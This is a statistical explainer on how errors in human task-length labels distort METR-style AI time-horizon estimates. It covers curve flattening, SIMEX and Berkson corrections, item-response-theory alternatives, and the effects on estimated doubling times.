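success rate at W ≈ Φ(β(log h − m)/(1.7√(1 + β²v/2.89)))

The square root is greater than 1 for both kinds of error, so both flatten the curve. Classical error flattens it more, because m also changes only λ times as fast as the label.

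The measured 50% horizon is the label at which m equals log h. With Berkson error, this is log h itself, so the horizon is right. With classical error, solving for W gives

log ĥ = μ + (log h − μ)/λ

where ĥ is the measured horizon. The error pushes every horizon away from the suite's average length, and horizons that are already far from the average move the most.

Suppose the average length is 30 minutes and λ is 0.9. A true horizon of 8 hours is 16 times the average. Raising 16 to the power 1/0.9 gives 21.8, so the measured horizon is 21.8 × 30 minutes, or about 10.9 hours. A true horizon of 2 minutes is a fifteenth of the average, and the measured horizon is about 1.5 minutes. A true horizon of 30 minutes is still measured as 30 minutes.

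### Why the longest labels tend to be too long

The stretching happens because many of the longest labels are overestimates for shorter, more common tasks.

For example, suppose a suite contains 80 tasks that truly take 4 hours and 20 that take 16 hours. In each group, half the labels are right, a quarter are four times too long and a quarter are four times too short. Thirty tasks are then labeled "16 hours", and 20 of those really take 4 hours.

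A model that always passes tasks that truly take 4 hours and always fails those that take 16 would pass all the tasks labelled 1 hour, 89% of those labelled 4 hours, 67% of those labelled 16 hours and none of those labelled 64 hours. Its true horizon is between 4 and 16 hours, but its measured horizon is between 16 and 64. The measured success curve also falls gradually, although the true one drops straight from 100% to zero.

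The same thing happens in reverse at the short end, where many of the shortest labels are too short.

The effect is probably smaller across METR's whole suite than in the 30-minute example. METR's figures for label noise imply an average error variance of about 0.4 in the natural logarithm of length. If task lengths were spread evenly over a factor of 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, their variance would be about 7, and λ would be about 0.94. An 8-hour horizon would then appear to be about 9.5 hours.

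But the formula assumes that labels are equally noisy at every length, and METR's labels are not. METR treats its 66 shortest tasks as having no label error, while most of the labels for its longest tasks are estimates. The single λ therefore probably understates the stretching for the strongest models and overstates it for the weakest.

### Why a flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon

A model with a true 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1 passes 80% of tasks that truly take 2 hours. Suppose half of the tasks labelled "2 hours" really take 1 hour and the other half take 4. The model passes 89% of the 1-hour tasks and 67% of the 4-hour ones, for an average of 78%. Its gain on the easier tasks is smaller than its loss on the harder ones because its pass rate was already close to 100%. It reaches 80% only on tasks with shorter labels, so its measured 80% horizon is less than 2 hours.

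At the 50% point, the gains and losses in success rate from mislabelled task lengths cancel. For a model with a 50% time horizon of 8 hours, tasks labelled "8 hours" that really take 4 or 16 hours have success rates of 67% and 33%, which average to 50%.

The table applies the normal approximation to three invented models with a β of 1. The average task length is 30 minutes, λ is 0.9, and the standard deviation of the label error is 0.63, which is between METR's figures for one baseline and for two. The Berkson column uses an error of the same size.

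| True 50% horizon | Measured 50%, classical error | True 80% horizon | Measured 80%, classical error | Measured 80%, Berkson error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 1.5 min | 30 s | 17 s | 27 s |
| 30 min | 30 min | 7.5 min | 5.9 min | 6.8 min |
| 8 h | 10.9 h | 2 h | 2.1 h | 1.8 h |

The measured 80% horizon is too short in every case except that of the strongest model with classical error, where the stretching slightly outweighs the flattening. Label error can therefore make a leading model's 50% horizon much too long while leaving its 80% horizon about right.

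### Can bad durations explain a very flat curve?

Some conclusions about AI depend on how steep the success curve is. If the curve is steep, a modest improvement can take models from nearly always failing tasks of a certain length to nearly always passing them. If it is shallow, each new model does a little better on tasks of every length. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) find a shallow curve in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, and argue from it that AI will automate work gradually.

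In their data, workers rated 41 language models' responses to 12,078 examples of tasks from the workers' own occupations and reported how long each task would take a person. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Across 60,845 evaluations, making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by only 0.27. At an average success rate of 60%, this is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points. When the researchers refitted METR's original data, the same increase in length lowered the log-odds by 1.08.

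The fitted success curve for all models together crosses 50% at a task length of about 100 hours and 80% at less than three seconds. Time horizons are not very informative when the curve is this flat.

Mertens and colleagues tested whether errors in the reported durations could explain the difference. They assumed a true slope of −1.08, added random error to the durations, and refitted the curve 1,000 times for each size of error. The average slope reached −0.27 only when half of the durations were wrong by more than a factor of 5.5. They considered errors that large implausible, but accepted that error could have flattened the slope somewhat.

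A tenth of the reported durations were half an hour or less, and a tenth were 25 hours or more, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 in their natural logarithm. A median error of a factor of 5.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.5 on the same scale. These make the reliability ratio, λ, about 0.26, close to the 0.25 ratio of the two slopes.

However, the simulation treats the reported durations as the true ones and adds error to them. If the reported durations already contain classical error, the true durations are less spread out, and a smaller error is enough to flatten the curve. For λ to be 0.25, error has to account for three quarters of the variance in the reported durations. This requires an error with a standard deviation of about 1.3, or a median error of only a factor of 2.4.

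An error of that size is plausible. The errors in METR's own task-length estimates have a standard deviation of 1.05, which is a median error of about a factor of two, and the workers in this survey judged tasks from short written descriptions. If their errors were as large as METR's, λ would be about a half and the true slope about −0.5. Errors in the durations could then explain roughly a twofold difference in slope, out of the fourfold difference. This holds only for classical error, since Berkson error with a standard deviation of 1.3 would flatten the steeper curve by only about 6%.

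Mertens and colleagues also considered other explanations. Combining models of different abilities can flatten a curve, but with few exceptions the curves for individual models were no steeper. The very short tasks in METR's suite don't explain the gap either, because METR's slope was still −0.99 without them.

They think the type of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while many of theirs are open-ended. Subject matter doesn't seem to be the main difference, since the slope for computing and mathematical jobs was −0.29, close to the overall figure.

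Subjective ratings may also have flattened the curve. If raters wrongly accept 20% of bad answers and wrongly reject 20% of good ones, a true fall in success from 90% to 10% appears as a fall from 74% to 26%, which roughly halves the change in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues think noise in the ratings is unlikely to have biased their estimates much, but they don't measure how often raters disagree about the same answer.

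### Failures on very easy tasks

A few unexpected failures on easy tasks can flatten a curve even if every task-length label is right. The logistic fit heavily penalises a curve that gives a very low probability to an observed result. If a curve predicts 99.9% success on a task and the model fails, the penalty is log 1,000, or 6.9, about the same as for ten failures on tasks where the curve predicts 50%. A shallower curve avoids most of this penalty because it predicts a lower chance of success on easy tasks.

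This is why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR counted its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes. The same change almost doubled the model's 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. These figures imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The other models' 50% horizons changed much less, probably because they are further from the end of the suite.

Some failures on easy tasks may come from label error, if the tasks take longer than their labels indicate. Others are probably slips. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once every 100 to 200 attempts.

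METR also made its own curves too shallow by mistake. Until March 2026, its fitting program penalised steep curves (regularisation). Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

### Other ways to fit the curve

The sensitivity to easy tasks comes from the logistic curve, so METR tried about ten alternatives. One gave every model the same slope. Another multiplied all predicted success rates by 0.995 to allow for occasional slips. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or minimised squared errors, which limits the penalty for any one unexpected result. Others averaged success rates over tasks of similar length without assuming a curve shape.

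For Opus 4.6, the choice of method changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The alternatives mostly gave shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons than the standard fit, as you would expect if the standard curve is too flat. Using a shared slope lowered the 50% horizon to a little over 8 hours, and allowing for slips lowered it less, to about 11 hours.

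METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the rest. The shared slope gave the best predictions on both measures METR used. This suggests that much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is noise, and that Opus 4.6's unusually long horizon is partly due to a poorly estimated slope. Several other methods predicted about as well as the standard curve, so this test can't show which shape is right.

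Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. A logistic curve cannot fit that flat stretch. Both of their models predicted held-out results better than the ordinary shared-slope curve on all 12 measures they tried, although the gain for most individual models was too small to distinguish from chance.

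Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide. Bad labels may partly explain the flat stretch, because baseliners spent much of their time on short tasks reading instructions, and reading time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for a model.

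### Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

Even with perfect labels, some one-hour tasks would be much harder for AI than others. If this variation in difficulty is unrelated to length, it affects the success curve in the same way as Berkson error. A model fails some short tasks because they are unusually hard and passes some long ones because they are unusually easy, so its curve is flatter than it would be if all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

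You can't infer how a model's failures arise from a shallow success curve. Zhao proved that any logistic success curve with a β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant risk of failure per minute, as long as that risk differs enough between tasks. On METR's current suite, 19 of the 20 models Zhao analysed had an estimated β in that range.

Errors in task-length labels make the measured success curve flatter than the true one, so an analyst should try to correct for them. Real variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length also flattens the curve, but this needs no correction because the flatter curve correctly describes a model's chance of success on a randomly chosen task of a given length.

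Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which each task has its own difficulty and used it to calculate two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon was about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen tasks, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes.

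Moss first took METR's figure to describe tasks of average difficulty, and concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. A METR researcher replied that the standard fit uses every run on every task, so the result is closer to describing randomly chosen tasks, and Moss withdrew that part of the argument. The researcher added that correcting for noisy labels should raise METR's 80% horizons, but only to the true figure for randomly chosen tasks, because going further would remove real variation in difficulty.

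Stopping at the right point is hard because METR's public data give only one length per task. If most models fail a task labeled as one hour, the label may be too short or the task may be unusually hard for models. Timing more people on the task would show which, but running the models again would not.

Moss's very short horizons may partly reflect this problem. A statistician who works with METR pointed out that Moss's measure of difficulty includes tasks with only estimated lengths, so errors in the estimates count as differences in difficulty. The statistician modeled those tasks separately and got 80% horizons for recent leading models that were about twice METR's. For the newest model in the discussion, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's was about 5. Doubling METR's figure would give about 84 minutes, nearly 17 times Moss's.

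## Can the effect of wrong task lengths be estimated and removed?

Analysts can roughly estimate how much wrong task lengths distort time horizons, but they can't yet remove the distortion with confidence. METR's best guess in March 2026 was that correcting the lengths would shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Other researchers rely less on the labels by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results.

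### How SIMEX works

An analyst can't remove the error from task-length labels without knowing the true lengths, but can estimate its effect by adding more error and seeing how the results change. This method is called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. The analyst adds random error to the recorded lengths, refits the model, and repeats this many times to get an average result. The variance of the added error is ζ times the variance of the error already in the data, so the total error variance is 1 + ζ times the original. After doing this for several values of ζ, the analyst fits a curve to the averages and extends it back to ζ = −1, where the total error variance would be zero.

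METR writes this noise multiplier as λ, but it has nothing to do with the reliability ratio λ. Zhao's symbol, ζ, avoids the confusion.

According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, analysts usually set ζ to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with 100 repeats at each level. If a straight line has a true slope of 1 and the error has the same variance as the true values, the fitted slope is 1/(2 + ζ). This is 0.5 in the original data (ζ = 0), 0.33 at ζ = 1 and 0.25 at ζ = 2. Setting ζ to −1 gives the true slope of 1.

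An analyst who didn't know the formula would have to guess the curve's shape. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) lists the three usual choices: a straight line, a parabola and a curve of the form a + b/(c + ζ). In this example, a straight line through the five slopes gives a corrected value of 0.60, a parabola gives 0.75, and only the third form recovers the true slope. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that the right form is known for simple linear regression, but analysts would have to estimate it in most other settings.

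SIMEX is popular because it works with any model that an analyst can refit and doesn't require a formula for the bias. But *Does Timing Matter?* points out that the correction is only as accurate as the assumed size and type of the error.

### METR's corrected horizons

METR based the added noise on its own measurements of label error. It multiplied each label by a random factor whose logarithm had a variance of ζ × 0.78²/n for a task with n successful baselines, and ζ × 1.05² for a task with an estimated length. It left the 66 shortest tasks unchanged. For each value of ζ, METR created 200 noisy versions of the task lengths, fitted the success curve to each one, and then fitted this relationship to the resulting horizons:

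horizon with added noise/original horizon = exp(cζ)

Setting ζ to −1 gives a corrected horizon of exp(−c) times the original.

METR doesn't derive the exponential form, but it agrees with the approximation for classical error in a success curve. Let μ be the suite's average log length, h the true horizon and r the variance of the label error divided by the variance of the true log lengths. The measured horizon is then

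log ĥ = μ + (log h − μ)(1 + (1 + ζ)r)

The logarithm of the horizon changes linearly with ζ, so the horizon changes exponentially. This holds if all labels are equally noisy and log task lengths are normally distributed, but neither is quite true of METR's suite.

With METR's standard success curve, the correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The table gives the corrected horizons for four kinds of curve, with the change from the uncorrected figure in brackets. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, with task failure here in place of death.

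| Success curve | 50% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks | 80% horizon, private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) | 1 h 1 min (+19%) |
| Logistic with occasional slips | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) | 1 h 11 min (+22%) |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) | 1 h 3 min (−3%) |
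| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) | 1 h 7 min (+20%) |

The correction narrows the range of the four curves' 50% horizons on the full suite from about 8.4 to 12 hours down to 6.8 to 7.9 hours. The shared-slope horizon barely changes, which suggests that label noise affects the estimate for Opus 4.6 mainly through the model's own poorly determined slope. A forecaster who used the uncorrected shared-slope curve would already be close to the corrected values.

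Removing the public tasks and correcting for noise together cut the standard estimate by 55%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. That is at the bottom of METR's published interval for Opus 4.6.

For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to 50% horizons. It raised 80% horizons fairly consistently across models.

### How uncertain the correction is

The 36% reduction reverses the average effect of noise, but METR's labels contain one particular set of errors, whose effect could be larger or smaller than average. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by 57% on the fitted trend. Across individual noisy datasets, the 95% range ran from no change to a 150% increase. Reversing those changes gives reductions of 0% to 60%, the same range METR says it can't rule out. For 80% horizons, METR suggests an increase of about 20%, with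 anything from 0% to 50% possible.

The result also depends on the noise figures used. Allowing for noise in the baselines that METR used for comparison could lower its noise figure for estimated labels from 1.05 to about 0.89. In a LessWrong comment, a data science student named Korenblit calculated a figure of 1.25 from a METR statistician's recollection that only about 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the baseline time. If nearly all of the effect on Opus 4.6 comes from estimated labels, the reduction would be about 28% with a figure of 0.89 and 47% with 1.25.

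The distribution of the errors also matters. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* lists normally distributed errors among the conditions for SIMEX to converge on the right answer. METR found that a normal distribution fitted the logarithms of baseline times reasonably well. Korenblit tested several distributions on the same kind of data and found that a Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme values, predicted them better. If Korenblit is right, most baselines are more accurate than METR's single figure implies, and a few are much less accurate. One very inaccurate label on a long task could then matter more than the general noise.

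METR's simulation also gives every task an independent error. But the same people timed several tasks, so some real errors are shared, which makes the effect of the real errors harder to predict.

SIMEX can fail when a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. METR tried it with LOESS, a curve that averages success rates over tasks of similar length, but in some noisy datasets the curve never fell to 50%, so there was no horizon to extrapolate from.

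### Capping the longest labels

As a much simpler check, METR also lowered every label above 8 hours to 8 hours. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons.

Shortening labels tends to shorten horizons whether or not the original labels were wrong, so the reduction doesn't show that the long labels are overestimates. METR considers it more informative that some models' horizons stayed above 8 hours. These models pass more than half of the longest tasks even if all of them are really only 8 hours long, so gross overestimates of a few tasks can't fully explain their long horizons. However, the exact values of these horizons depend entirely on the shape of the fitted curve, because none of the shortened labels exceed 8 hours.

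Capping task lengths at 8 hours is a limited test because it leaves a 2-hour task labelled "6 hours" unchanged, and it lowers the labels of tasks that really do take more than 8 hours.

### When SIMEX corrects too much

SIMEX is designed for classical error, in which labels scatter around true lengths. Zhao shows that it can give misleading results for Berkson error, in which true lengths scatter around the labels.

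Zhao's argument comes from a study of whether a model's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. For each model, Zhao compares the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. Two successes are less likely than one, so the two-run curve falls to any given success rate at a shorter task length. Under Zhao's assumptions, the gap between the curves is a constant number of doublings of task length, θ, and its value shows how the risk changes.

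The lemma describes how label error changes that gap. If the true log length of tasks with recorded log length w is a + bw plus random scatter unrelated to w, the gap measured on the recorded scale is θ/b. With Berkson error, b is 1, so the measured gap is correct. With classical error, if log lengths and errors are both normally distributed, b equals the reliability ratio, which is less than 1, so the measured gap is too large.

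Zhao's numerical example uses label errors with standard deviations of 1.13 and 1.51 doublings. These are METR's figures for one baseline (0.78) and for an estimate (1.05), converted to doublings. If the errors are classical, they make the gap look 5.8% and 10.9% too large, respectively. If they are Berkson errors, the gap is unbiased, and applying SIMEX over-corrects it by 5.5% and 9.9%, which is nearly as much bias as SIMEX removes in the classical case.

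The same problem affects time horizons. With Berkson error, and r now the error variance divided by the variance of the recorded log lengths, the approximation for the measured horizon becomes

log ĥ = μ + (log h − μ)(1 + ζr)

Suppose a model's true horizon is 8 hours, the average task takes 30 minutes and r is 1/9. The table gives the horizons an analyst would find.

| Noise multiplier ζ | Classical error | Berkson error |
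|---|---|---|
| 1 (noise added) | 14.8 h | 10.9 h |
| 0 (original data) | 10.9 h | 8.0 h |
| −1 (extrapolated) | 8.0 h | 5.9 h |

Adding noise raises the horizon by 36% in both columns, so the analyst can't tell from the rise which column applies. The extrapolation recovers the true 8 hours if the error is classical, but it makes a correct horizon 26% too short if the error is Berkson.

If half of the error variance in METR's labels were Berkson error, the correction for Opus 4.6 would be about half as large on a logarithmic scale, and the horizon would be about 9.6 hours instead of 7.6. If all of it were Berkson error, the 50% horizon would need no correction. METR's range of 0% to 60% already includes that possibility.

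Zhao's results weakly suggest that the estimated labels contain more classical error than the baseline times. Across models, the median estimate of θ was 0.78 on tasks with baseline times and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times. More classical error in the estimated labels would produce this difference, but Zhao notes that a different mix of tasks could also produce it. The success rates and recorded lengths aren't enough to determine the size of the error, so Zhao uses the lemma to test how sensitive the results are to error, not to correct them.

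### Estimating difficulty separately from length

Item-response theory, which exam designers use to score students and questions together, offers another approach. It treats a task's difficulty as an unknown quantity and estimates it from which models pass. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that model j passes task i is

p = σ(a_i(θ_j − b_i))

Here θ_j is the model's ability (not Zhao's gap), b_i is the task's difficulty, and a_i is its discrimination, which is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Human time then helps predict difficulty but doesn't fully determine it.

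Moss used this approach in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. In the model, a task's difficulty is a linear function of its log length, plus a random amount specific to that task. A 10-minute task that is unusually hard for AI may be as hard as an average 50-minute task. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and that a task two standard deviations harder is as hard as an average task about 23 times as long.

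Because of this spread, Moss's horizons for typical tasks (those of average difficulty for their length) and for randomly chosen tasks differ widely at 80% success, though they agree at 50%. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for randomly chosen ones.

If noisy labels lower METR's 80% horizons, as the METR researcher argues, the random-task horizon should be between METR's 42 minutes and the 110 minutes for typical tasks. The METR statistician's estimate, roughly double METR's, is in that range, and Moss's estimate of 5 minutes is below it.

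The spread in difficulty that Moss estimated also seems too small to explain the gap between the two horizons. Under the normal approximation, a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 4.7 can lower an 80% horizon by a factor of at most 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7, but Moss's two horizons for this model differ by a factor of 22. Differences in discrimination between tasks may account for some of the rest, because a model's success rate rises only slowly on tasks that separate strong and weak models poorly, even when those tasks are very short.

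The statistician's model treated estimated labels separately and defined the horizon using only tasks that people had completed. Its 50% horizons were often somewhat higher than METR's, partly because of which tasks it used, but most were within METR's intervals.

Moss treated every recorded time as exact, but expected the gap between typical and random tasks to narrow in a model that treated the true times as unknown. Korenblit later built such a model. Raising the assumed error in estimated labels from 0.8 to 1.25 changed its results little. This is mildly reassuring, although Korenblit's comment doesn't give corrected horizons for individual AI models.

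### Letting difficulty rise unevenly with length

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between difficulty and log length with a flexible curve, or spline, which can never fall but can rise at different rates. In the fuller of their two models, a task's difficulty is

difficulty = f(log2 t) + family effect + task effect

where f is the spline. The family effect captures what related tasks have in common, and the task effect is the remaining variation. The model also allows for repeated runs of the same task giving similar results. To find a time horizon, the researchers average the success rate over the family and task effects at each length, then look for the length at which the average falls to 50%.

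The spline is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities in their model, before converting those abilities to minutes. After rescaling, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's published horizons may therefore measure relative ability very well even where they are wrong as lengths of time.

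This method corrects the shape of the curve but not errors in the labels. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are well measured, so any label error becomes part of the spline or of the variation around it. If many of the longest labels are overestimates, the method's horizon estimates for the strongest AI models will also be too long. They also warn that difficulty could rise much faster or slower on tasks longer than those in the current suite. A straight line fitted to today's tasks would not show such a change.

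### Inferring length from model performance

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use item-response theory to estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed. They fitted one two-parameter model to results from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the cybersecurity test Cybench. They then used METR's labels to convert difficulty into time:

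log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line fitted METR's tasks well, with an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26. A task two units harder than a typical one-hour task would therefore get an inferred length of about 5 hours.

Random errors in METR's labels distort this regression less than they distort a success curve, because the label is now the outcome rather than the explanatory variable. They add scatter but don't flatten the fitted line. A tendency to overestimate the length of the hardest tasks would still change its slope.

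Liu and colleagues checked the inferred lengths against human records. On Cybench, 92.3% were between half and twice the time people took to first solve the task in the original contests. On SWE-bench Verified, the inferred times rose with the annotators' time categories and matched them better than estimates by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did. But the Cybench check left out the tasks for which forecasters most need good labels, those that no model had solved, because the method can't estimate their difficulty reliably.

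The method also risks being circular. Liu and colleagues justify the straight line by assuming that AI capability grows exponentially over time and combining this with METR's finding that time horizons do too. They then report exponential growth in horizons as independent support for METR's finding. The line also fits METR's timed tasks well, and that evidence doesn't depend on the assumption. But the conversion into hours still comes from METR's labels, so the support is only partly independent.

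A deeper problem is that inferred lengths measure how hard tasks are for AI. A task that takes a person five minutes but that most models fail gets a long inferred length. Success then falls almost by definition as inferred length rises, so a curve fitted to these lengths can't show whether human time predicts what AI can do.

BRIDGE's horizons also measure something slightly different from METR's. METR's horizon is the task length at which a model passes half the time, while BRIDGE's is the average length of tasks whose difficulty matches the model's ability. When difficulty and length aren't perfectly correlated, BRIDGE's figure is closer to the suite's average length. With an R² of 0.81, its distance from the average log length is 81% of what it would be if difficulty were regressed on length. If the average task took 30 minutes, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, METR's first figure for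 Opus 4.5, would become about 3.1 hours. This could explain part of why BRIDGE puts the best models of late 2025 at only about two hours.

The link between the benchmarks also depends on few models. Only six had results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and the newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The abilities of later models are estimated entirely from the other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found that the estimated difficulties hardly changed when they removed half of the results at random, but that test doesn't show what would happen if the human times were wrong.

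### The data that outside analysts lack

METR's public results show whether each task's length came from a baseline or an estimate. Moss worked without the individual human times, but Korenblit later reported finding run-level data in METR's public repository and used it to measure how much baseline times vary. Another outside analysis, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, compares human and AI success rates using METR's baseline data, so at least some failed human attempts also appear to be available.

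To choose the right SIMEX correction, analysts need the original estimates for tasks that METR later timed. Regressing the log baseline times on the log estimates would give the slope b in Zhao's lemma, at least for tasks that people finished. A slope near 1 would be evidence of Berkson error, and a lower slope would be evidence of classical error. Korenblit had to rely on a remembered summary of these comparisons, which suggests that the data are not public. Anonymous codes for the baseliners would also let analysts simulate shared errors.

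Checking Nguyen and Fithian's spline or BRIDGE's inferred lengths on very long tasks would require timed human attempts. Even METR had no such attempts for most of the longest tasks when it released its current suite.

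## Does measurement error change the estimated rate of progress?

Random errors in models' time horizons make the estimated doubling time less certain, but on average they don't make progress look faster or slower. Errors that grow or shrink with task length do bias the estimate, because newer models' horizons depend on longer tasks. These errors probably change METR's estimated doubling time since 2019 by only about 10%, but they could change the apparent pace within 2025 far more.

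### Error in horizons and error in dates

Classical error in task-length labels flattens a success curve because task length is the explanatory variable. The trend line's explanatory variable is the release date, which is public. Even if every date were wrong by about two weeks, the reliability ratio for models released over three years would be above 0.99, so the slope would hardly change.

The noisy quantity is the horizon, which is the outcome:

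log2 H = a + bd + e

Here d is the release date in years, b is the number of doublings per year, and e is measurement error plus any real departure from the trend. The doubling time D is 1/b. Least squares estimates b as the covariance of log2 H and d, divided by the variance of d. If e is unrelated to release date, it adds nothing to the covariance on average, so the expected slope is right. Its standard error is

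SE(b) = s/√Σ(d_j − d̄)²

where s is the standard deviation of e, d_j is the release date of model j and d̄ is the average date.

METR's January 2026 trend used 11 models released over 2.7 years, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose the release dates were evenly spaced and each model's horizon had a 95% interval of a factor of two either way. Then s, the standard deviation of the error in each horizon, would be 0.51 doublings, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be 0.18 doublings a year. The estimated doubling time of 131 days is equivalent to 2.79 doublings a year, so the 95% interval for the doubling time would run from 116 to 150 days.

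METR gives a wider interval, 107 to 161 days. One likely reason is that the errors aren't independent. If the suite's long tasks happen to be easy for AI, all the recent models' horizons rise together, which makes the fitted line steeper.

Trends over short periods are much less certain. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 forum post, estimates from METR's data that time horizons doubled every three months among models released in 2025. With six models spread evenly over ten months and the same error in each horizon, the 95% interval around three months would run from 2.2 to 4.7 months. Halving the period doubles the standard error even if the number of models stays the same.

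The newest horizon estimates are the noisiest, but ordinary least squares weights every model equally. Opus 4.6's 95% interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings. If measurement error were the only source of scatter, weighting each model by the inverse of its error variance would give Opus 4.6 about 30% of the weight of a model whose 95% interval extends a factor of two in each direction.

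### Errors that grow with task length

Suppose that labels overstate task lengths in proportion to L^γ, where L is the true length. Each label is then cL^(1+γ) for some constant c, and a model whose true horizon is h has a measured horizon of ch^(1+γ). In logarithms, the measured horizon is

log c + (1 + γ) log h

Each real doubling therefore appears as 1 + γ doublings, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by 1 + γ. The constant c shifts the level of the trend but doesn't change the doubling time.

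If γ is 0.1, the label of a 16-hour task is inflated about twice as much as that of a 1-minute task, and a measured doubling time of 131 days corresponds to a true one of 144 days. Witkin argues that specialists save more time on long tasks, which would have the same effect. A fivefold saving on the longest tasks corresponds to a γ of about 0.21.

γ is negative if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners. A γ of −0.1 would turn a measured 131 days into a true 118.

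Random label error can have the same effect as a positive γ. Classical error flattens each model's success curve and pushes measured horizons away from the suite's average length, which multiplies the distances between them on the logarithmic scale by 1/λ. The trend line becomes steeper by the same factor, so progress between models looks faster and the measured doubling time is λ times the true one.

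The size of the effect depends on how widely the task lengths are spread. The table uses METR's noise figures for single baselines and for estimates.

| Spread of true lengths | Standard deviation of log length | λ, single baselines | λ, estimates | True doubling time if the measured one is 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds to 30 hours | 3 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 140 to 147 days |
| 10 minutes to 30 hours | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 166 to 195 days |

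METR's suite is close to the first row. A benchmark with only long tasks and labels no better than METR's would be closer to the second, and its trend could make progress look up to 50% faster than it was.

The noise in METR's task-length labels varies with task length, so it changes the trend's curvature more than its overall slope. The SIMEX correction in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) substantially changed 50% horizons only for the newest models. Noise that mostly lengthens the newest models' horizons makes progress appear to accelerate.

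### Plotting only record-setting models

METR fits its headline trend to models that had the longest measured horizon when they came out. A model can set a record because it is better than earlier models or because measurement error happened to raise its measured horizon, so record-setters' measured horizons tend to be too long.

For example, suppose five developers release equally capable models in the same month. All five attempt the same tasks, so part of their error is shared and can't affect which model comes first. If half of the error variance is specific to each model, those specific errors have a standard deviation of about 0.36 doublings. The highest of five results is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, or 0.42 doublings, which makes the record 34% too long.

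If this selection were equally strong at every date, it would shift the trend's level but not its slope. But it has probably become stronger. The first model in a dataset sets a record automatically. Later, more developers were releasing strong models, and measurement error grew as those models neared the upper limit of the task suite. A change from no selection to selecting the best of five models would make the estimated doubling time about 3% too short over a trend of 13 doublings and 7% too short over six.

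A record score that is too high by chance also keeps better models off the trend. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 8 hours instead of the measured 12, a later model that METR correctly measured at 10 hours would not count as a record.

An analyst can avoid this bias by fitting the trend to every model tested, or by choosing models on some basis other than their measured horizon, such as each developer's main release. Moss used all the models in METR's current dataset and found a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days), the same as METR's figure. But most of those models had set records, so the agreement is only weak evidence that selection doesn't matter.

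### When the horizontal axis is noisy

Attenuation does affect a trend if the variable on the horizontal axis is an estimate. Outside researchers often have to estimate how much computing power a developer used to train a model. If their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, and the true amounts have a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural logarithms, the reliability ratio is 0.82. If doubling the computing power really doubled the time horizon, the fitted line would then show the horizon rising by only 77%.

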